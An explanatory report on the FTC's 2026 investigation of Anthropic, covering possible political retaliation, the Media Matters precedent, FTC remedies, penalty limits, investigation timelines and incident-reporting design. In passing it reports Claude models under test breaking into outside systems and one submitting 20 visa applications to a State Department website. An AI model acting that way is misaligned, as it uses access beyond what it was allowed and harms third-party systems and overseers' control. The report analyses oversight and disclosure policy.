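Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, responded to Anthropic's difficulties by recalling that his department had thrown the company out of its building. "Every passing day proves why that was the right move," he wrote. His post shows that a senior official welcomed the controls, but not that the Commerce Department imposed them for the same reason. A government could have a genuine security reason to restrict a model that is good at hacking, whatever its developer had said about regulation. To show unequal treatment, Anthropic would need to identify a rival's model with similar abilities that the Commerce Department did not restrict.

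### The White House and the FTC's independence

Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September, the day before the FTC's investigation became public, according to *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI developers to report incidents.

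Ferguson's second job gives him a reason to investigate incidents at any developer, regardless of the developer's politics. But it also ties the head of the FTC closely to the White House's AI policy, which makes it harder to assume that the president's opinion of a company doesn't influence the agency's choices.

The law used to give the FTC more independence from the president. From the agency's creation in 1914, Congress allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any of these grounds, saying only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

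On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by a 6–3 vote in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about President Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to fire another FTC commissioner.

The president can now fire FTC commissioners at will. A commissioner who thought the investigation of Anthropic was political would risk dismissal by trying to stop it. The FTC also can no longer answer a charge of political influence by saying that the president doesn't control its commissioners.

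But there is no public evidence that Trump or his staff used that power to tell the FTC to investigate Anthropic. The ruling left the First Amendment unchanged, so a president who can fire every commissioner still cannot lawfully use the agency to punish speech. The ruling might even help Anthropic in court, because the FTC would find it harder to argue that the president's remarks about the company were irrelevant to the agency's decisions.

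### Ferguson's statements and the contents of the demands

Ferguson's statements are more relevant to the FTC's motives than Trump's or Hegseth's. His complaint about scare tactics and a regulatory "moat" was about speech, and Anthropic is an obvious example of a company that warns of danger and asks for regulation. A critic could reasonably infer from this that the FTC's chairman resents such advocacy. However, he was complaining about AI firms in general. He also suggested that developers should be liable for hacks during their tests, which gives him a reason to act that is unrelated to anyone's opinions.

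The document demand would be more informative than these remarks. The FTC has an ordinary reason to ask for marketing materials, but would have much less reason to ask for Amodei's letters to legislators, drafts of his policy essays or records of Anthropic's political donations. The list from Curi's unnamed source includes nothing of that kind, but it gives only broad categories.

### Whether the FTC would have acted anyway

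Anthropic's incidents make it hard to argue that the FTC needed a political reason to send its demands. If the agency had ignored the incidents while demanding documents from OpenAI, it would have had to explain why it was favoring Anthropic.

The FTC apparently opened its investigation before Anthropic found any of the intrusions, so Anthropic can counter that the intrusions cannot explain the agency's initial interest in the company. Its claim about how the investigation began would be much stronger if internal records showed that FTC staff had started with OpenAI and added Anthropic after a call from the White House.

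Even then, the FTC could argue that it would have sent the October demands anyway because of what it had learned since July. Anthropic would have to show that the agency would have left it alone despite the incidents, but the FTC's treatment of OpenAI suggests that it would not have.

### Media Matters and the legal route for a retaliation claim

A company that thinks the FTC is retaliating against it for its speech can say so in a petition to quash. If the agency rejects the petition, the company normally can't raise the claim in court until the FTC asks a court to enforce the demand. The Supreme Court explained this rule in *FTC v. Claire Furnace Co.* (1927), holding that recipients suffer no harm before enforcement begins and can defend themselves fully once it does.

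The most important recent exception involves Media Matters for America, a nonprofit media watchdog. In November 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed companies' ads next to antisemitic posts. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent Media Matters investigative demands, which federal courts blocked as likely retaliation.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, sent Media Matters a 16-page demand of its own. The agency asked for 20 categories of information, including the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. The demand did not include the required description of the suspected violation and the law involved.

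Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand while the case continued. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025) summarizes her decision as finding that Media Matters was likely to show that the FTC would not have sent the demand without a retaliatory motive. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, called it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

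The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction and lost 2–1. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the majority explained that the recipient of a sweeping demand need not wait for enforcement if the demand is already causing concrete harm to its First Amendment rights. Media Matters had provided evidence of such harm. Other groups had stopped communicating with it, and it had held back from reporting on conditions the FTC had attached to a merger.

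To win a retaliation claim, the recipient of a demand must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. In the Media Matters case, the FTC contested only causation at this stage. The judges presumed that agencies act in good faith, but called the facts "seemingly quite unprecedented." The demand to Media Matters followed two years of lawsuits and investigations aimed at the group. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had urged the FTC to take on "progressives" who were fighting disinformation, and he later hired senior staff who had insulted Media Matters, including by calling it "scum of the earth."

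The majority also warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles." The FTC could have won later by showing that it would have sent the demand for a legitimate reason.

The courts never reached that question. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025, since updated), the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters on 16 April 2026, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The two sides agreed on 1 May to drop the appeal, and Media Matters dismissed its case on 4 May. Media Matters announced that the FTC had promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. The case produced a preliminary ruling useful to other recipients of FTC demands, but no final decision on whether the FTC had broken the law.

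On the same day in April, the FTC also withdrew a demand it had sent to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets. By then, NewsGuard had produced more than 41,000 pages of documents. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that in October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC's investigation and a merger settlement had caused. Their ruling could affect how early a company like Anthropic can go to court.

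### How a claim by Anthropic would compare

Anthropic does not appear to have sued the FTC over its demands. If it did, it could easily show that the First Amendment protects its policy advocacy, but it would have more trouble showing immediate harm. Media Matters could point to reporting it had held back and partners it had lost, whereas Anthropic looks undeterred because it has told investors that it expects to continue its advocacy. That would not defeat the claim, because the test is whether an ordinary speaker would be deterred, but it would weaken any argument that Anthropic could not wait for the FTC to go to court.

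Causation would be harder to prove. The FTC's demand to Media Matters was mostly about journalism and advocacy, and the agency sent it without the required explanation. The document demand to Anthropic reportedly covers normal subjects for a consumer protection inquiry. The California ruling on the Pentagon's designation would help Anthropic show that the administration disliked its speech, but the company would also need evidence connecting that dislike to the FTC. Messages between the agency and the White House might provide that evidence. A comparison of the demands might also provide it, if it showed that the FTC asked OpenAI only about incidents but asked Anthropic about its lobbying as well.

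Even a successful claim might not stop the FTC. Techdirt, a technology blog strongly critical of Ferguson, reports that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, one month after a federal court called the agency's investigation of the group a First Amendment violation.

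## What the investigation could lead to

The FTC can close its investigation of Anthropic, settle with the company, bring a case before its own administrative judge or sue in federal court. It cannot simply fine Anthropic for a first violation of Section 5. An order about how the company advertises, tests or builds Claude is probably a bigger risk to it than a fine.

### Closing the investigation

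Under FTC rules, senior staff can close an investigation without a commission vote if they conclude that no corrective action is warranted. Closing an investigation does not clear the company, and the agency can reopen it.

The FTC might not tell the public if it closes the investigation. In a memo on its enforcement powers, the FTC (2025) explains that investigations are generally nonpublic, although it may acknowledge one that the target has disclosed in a filing with another government body, as Anthropic did in its S-1. Public companies must report regularly to the SEC, and people may first learn from one of Anthropic's reports that the investigation is over.

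### Settling or suing

The FTC can bring a case only if a majority of the commissioners taking part vote that they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law. That vote allows the FTC to file charges but does not establish that the company broke the law.

Many companies settle at this point by accepting a consent order, which binds their future conduct, often for 20 years. They do not have to admit liability, but they give up their right to appeal. The FTC normally takes public comments on the order for 30 days before making it final.

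If Anthropic refused to settle, the FTC could issue an administrative complaint. FTC staff would have to prove the charges at a trial before an administrative law judge. Either side could then appeal to the commissioners, who would be reviewing a case the Commission itself had brought. If the commissioners ruled against Anthropic, it could seek review in a federal appeals court.

The other route is a lawsuit under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. This wording makes it harder to sue over conduct that has stopped. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit threw out a suit over conduct that a drug company had ended almost five years earlier. Anthropic could similarly argue that it has fixed the open internet connection and added controls to its tests. A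 misleading sales page that was still online would be an easier target. An administrative complaint can cover past conduct, so the FTC might prefer that route for the intrusions.

### When the FTC can get civil penalties

The FTC normally cannot get civil penalties just because a company's advertising was unfair or deceptive, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. The company must have broken an FTC order or a specific rule. News reports often mention fines without explaining this limit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a remark by ABC News that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. The law firm Benesch wrote about an earlier investigation of OpenAI that companies found to have violated consumer protection laws may face fines. Both statements are true of some FTC cases, but not of an ordinary first case under Section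 5.

Even then, a federal court imposes the penalty. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The figure usually rises each January, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the inflation data it needed, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

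The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If a company disobeyed an order for a year and the court counted each day as one violation, the maximum would be about $19.4 million. If the court instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 affected customers, the maximum would be about $5.3 billion. Judges can set a much lower amount.

Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was possible because the company had allegedly broken an FTC order from 2012. Anthropic does not appear to be under an FTC order, so the Facebook case is a better guide to what Anthropic might pay for breaking a future order than to what it might pay in a first case.

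The main exception is a case under a specific rule or statute. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists several, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle charges under that act over its Prime service. Anthropic sells subscriptions too, but the reported list of documents the FTC wants does not mention billing.

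### Refunds after AMG Capital

For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) to win refunds as well as injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the section authorizes only injunctions. The case concerned payday lenders that had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and the ruling overturned an order to pay $1.27 billion.

The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act. If the company broke a rule, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative case and wait for any appeals to end. It must then convince a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Anthropic's July claim about its safeguards, for example, was perhaps premature, but making a premature claim is much less serious than fraud.

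A company may still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did when it agreed to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer." States also have powers the FTC lacks. California, for example, can seek up to $2,500 per violation of its unfair competition law, even in a first case, and the FTC can share evidence with state officials. Anthropic could therefore face greater financial risk from the states than from the FTC.

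### What FTC orders have required

Limits on advertising are the most common remedy in the FTC's AI cases. Its order against Workado bars the company from making claims about its AI detector's accuracy without reliable evidence. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims about its weapons scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. An equivalent order would require Anthropic to keep test results for each safety claim but not to change Claude.

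Some FTC orders require outside assessments. Facebook's 2012 order required an independent review of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The reviews were not a reliable safeguard. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, less than a year before the public learned how much user data Cambridge Analytica had obtained. An assessor of Anthropic would need access to test transcripts and staff, not just written policies. METR already has such access for its review of the four intrusions, but an FTC order could make access compulsory and specify who chooses the assessor.

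The FTC can also impose duties on executives personally. In January 2023 it finalized an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. If Rellas takes a senior role at another company that handles data on more than 25,000 people, he may have to set up a security program there. The FTC has continued to pursue executives under Ferguson. In January 2026 it sued the online advice service JustAnswer and its chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig, over subscriptions. To hold an executive liable, the FTC generally has to show that the person took part in the practice or had the authority to control it, and a demand for testimony does not establish either.

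The harshest orders require a company to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off, and that the company used some of their photos to train face recognition software. In 2021 Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

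WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 after allegedly collecting data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. It had to delete the data and any algorithms built on it. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because the case involved a children's privacy rule. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete the models.

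### The "model design changes" Anthropic warned of

Press accounts of the S-1, including Curi's, do not say which changes the company means, but the FTC's past orders suggest a few possibilities.

Deleting a model would be the most expensive remedy, because removing one set of data from a finished language model is difficult and Anthropic might have to train a replacement. Deletion makes most sense when a company obtained its training data unlawfully, since the company would otherwise keep the benefit of that data. The intrusions involved what Claude did during tests, not how Anthropic got its training data, so the FTC would have a much better argument for deletion if it found that Anthropic had broken its promise not to train on business customers' data by default. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke that promise.

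More plausibly, the FTC could require Anthropic to have Claude ask a user before it spends money or submits a form. The agency's 2014 settlement with Apple over children's purchases imposed a similar requirement. Apple had to get the account holder's informed consent before charging for anything bought in an app. Anthropic could probably build much of the confirmation step into the software around the model, so the change might not require retraining.

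The FTC could also restrict a particular use of a technology. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, alleging that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. For Anthropic, the equivalent might be a ban on testing a model's hacking skills without safeguards unless staff have checked that the test machine is offline. After *LabMD*, an order would need to be about that specific.

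An order to retrain or delete Claude seems the least likely of these outcomes. The FTC under Ferguson set aside the Rytr order partly because it burdened AI innovation, and he would have to explain why a much heavier burden was justified here. Limits on safety claims and specific rules for testing would fit his public statements better. They would also require less of Anthropic, because it has already added some controls to its tests.

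### How long investigations take

The table shows how long some earlier FTC investigations of technology companies took.

| Company and subject | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, user data | FTC confirmed it in March 2018 | $5 billion penalty and a new order, July 2019 | 16 months |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Company disclosed it in October 2023 | Settlement, November 2024 | 13 months |
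| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | FTC opened it in March 2021 | Lawsuit, June 2023; settlement, September 2025 | 27 months to the lawsuit, 54 to the settlement |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Press reported it in July 2023 | None announced | More than three years |

If the Anthropic investigation took as long as the Facebook and Evolv cases, counting from the FTC's confirmation in September 2026, it would end between the fall of 2027 and early 2028. This estimate may be too optimistic, because cases that ended in a public settlement are easier to find than ones that staff quietly dropped.

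The Amazon case also involved demands for executives' testimony. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, and Andy Jassy, its chief executive, asked the FTC to withdraw the demands. The FTC refused in September 2022 and sued Amazon nine months later. It later added three executives as defendants, but not Bezos or Jassy.

The precedent closest in subject is the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI. It became public when The Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted copy of the civil investigative demand, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices, or deceptive practices "relating to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm," according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation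 into OpenAI* (2023). The reference to reputational harm covered cases in which ChatGPT made up damaging statements about real people.

Benesch expected that the investigation might take several months. In October 2024, 15 months after the leak, the privacy group EPIC was still asking the FTC to open an investigation of OpenAI and seek the deletion of data or models, in its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024). The FTC appears never to have announced a lawsuit, settlement or closure in the 2023 case.

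The earlier investigation may have ended for political reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC could also have found too little evidence, or included the old questions in the 2026 investigation. The case shows that a long and detailed demand to a leading AI company can go years without a visible result.

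### Whether investigations discourage disclosure

Critics of the investigation could object that it punishes openness. Anthropic found and published its models' break-ins itself, and its executives now have to testify. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to disclose less about such incidents or not to look for them.

The government's response in October makes this objection more persuasive. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. The next day, leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, including Ferguson, publicly described Anthropic's disclosures as involving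 "fraudulent" use of government systems. The FTC issued its demand for documents five days later.

But the investigation apparently began before the disclosures, so they probably did not cause it. The demand also did not stop Anthropic from publishing its assessment of the UK government's test on 23 October, although the UK institute had already made that incident public.

Hiding an incident can also be much riskier than disclosing it. In November 2016 Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC about the company's data security. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on tens of millions of riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements instead of telling the FTC. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a felony, and the judge sentenced him to three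 years' probation.

Uber's example should deter a company from covering up a known incident. But it gives a company less reason to search for undiscovered ones, because a developer that skipped a search like Anthropic's would have had nothing to conceal.

Governments can also make reporting compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent while its rivals disclose. The Super Intelligence Force said in October that notification was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues noted that the Force's statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, and the statement cited an agreement with the AI companies rather than a statute. California's SB 53 is a law, and it requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. But it defines those incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so many of the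 Claude incidents may fall outside it. A rule that covered near misses and required companies to keep and search their test records would do more to solve the problem.

Aviation offers some evidence on how to design such a rule. The US aviation regulator started a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to trust the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports the following year. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

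Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring air traffic controllers to report incidents while protecting them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This suggests that compulsory reporting and legal protection work well together, but Denmark introduced them at the same time, so the figures cannot show which mattered more. Some of the new reports may have been about minor events that nobody had thought worth recording before.

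Such a system would be harder to build for AI. A pilot can remain anonymous among thousands of others, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Protection from penalties would also need an exception for cases in which a company deceived its customers. Section 21B of the FTC Act already protects certain businesses, such as internet service providers, from liability for voluntarily telling the FTC about suspected fraud, but it does not seem to cover a developer that reports its own model's behavior.

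If fear of the FTC is making AI companies secretive, the best evidence would be a rise in the share of incidents that victims and outside researchers reveal before the companies do. A fall in the number of disclosures would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the models had become safer.
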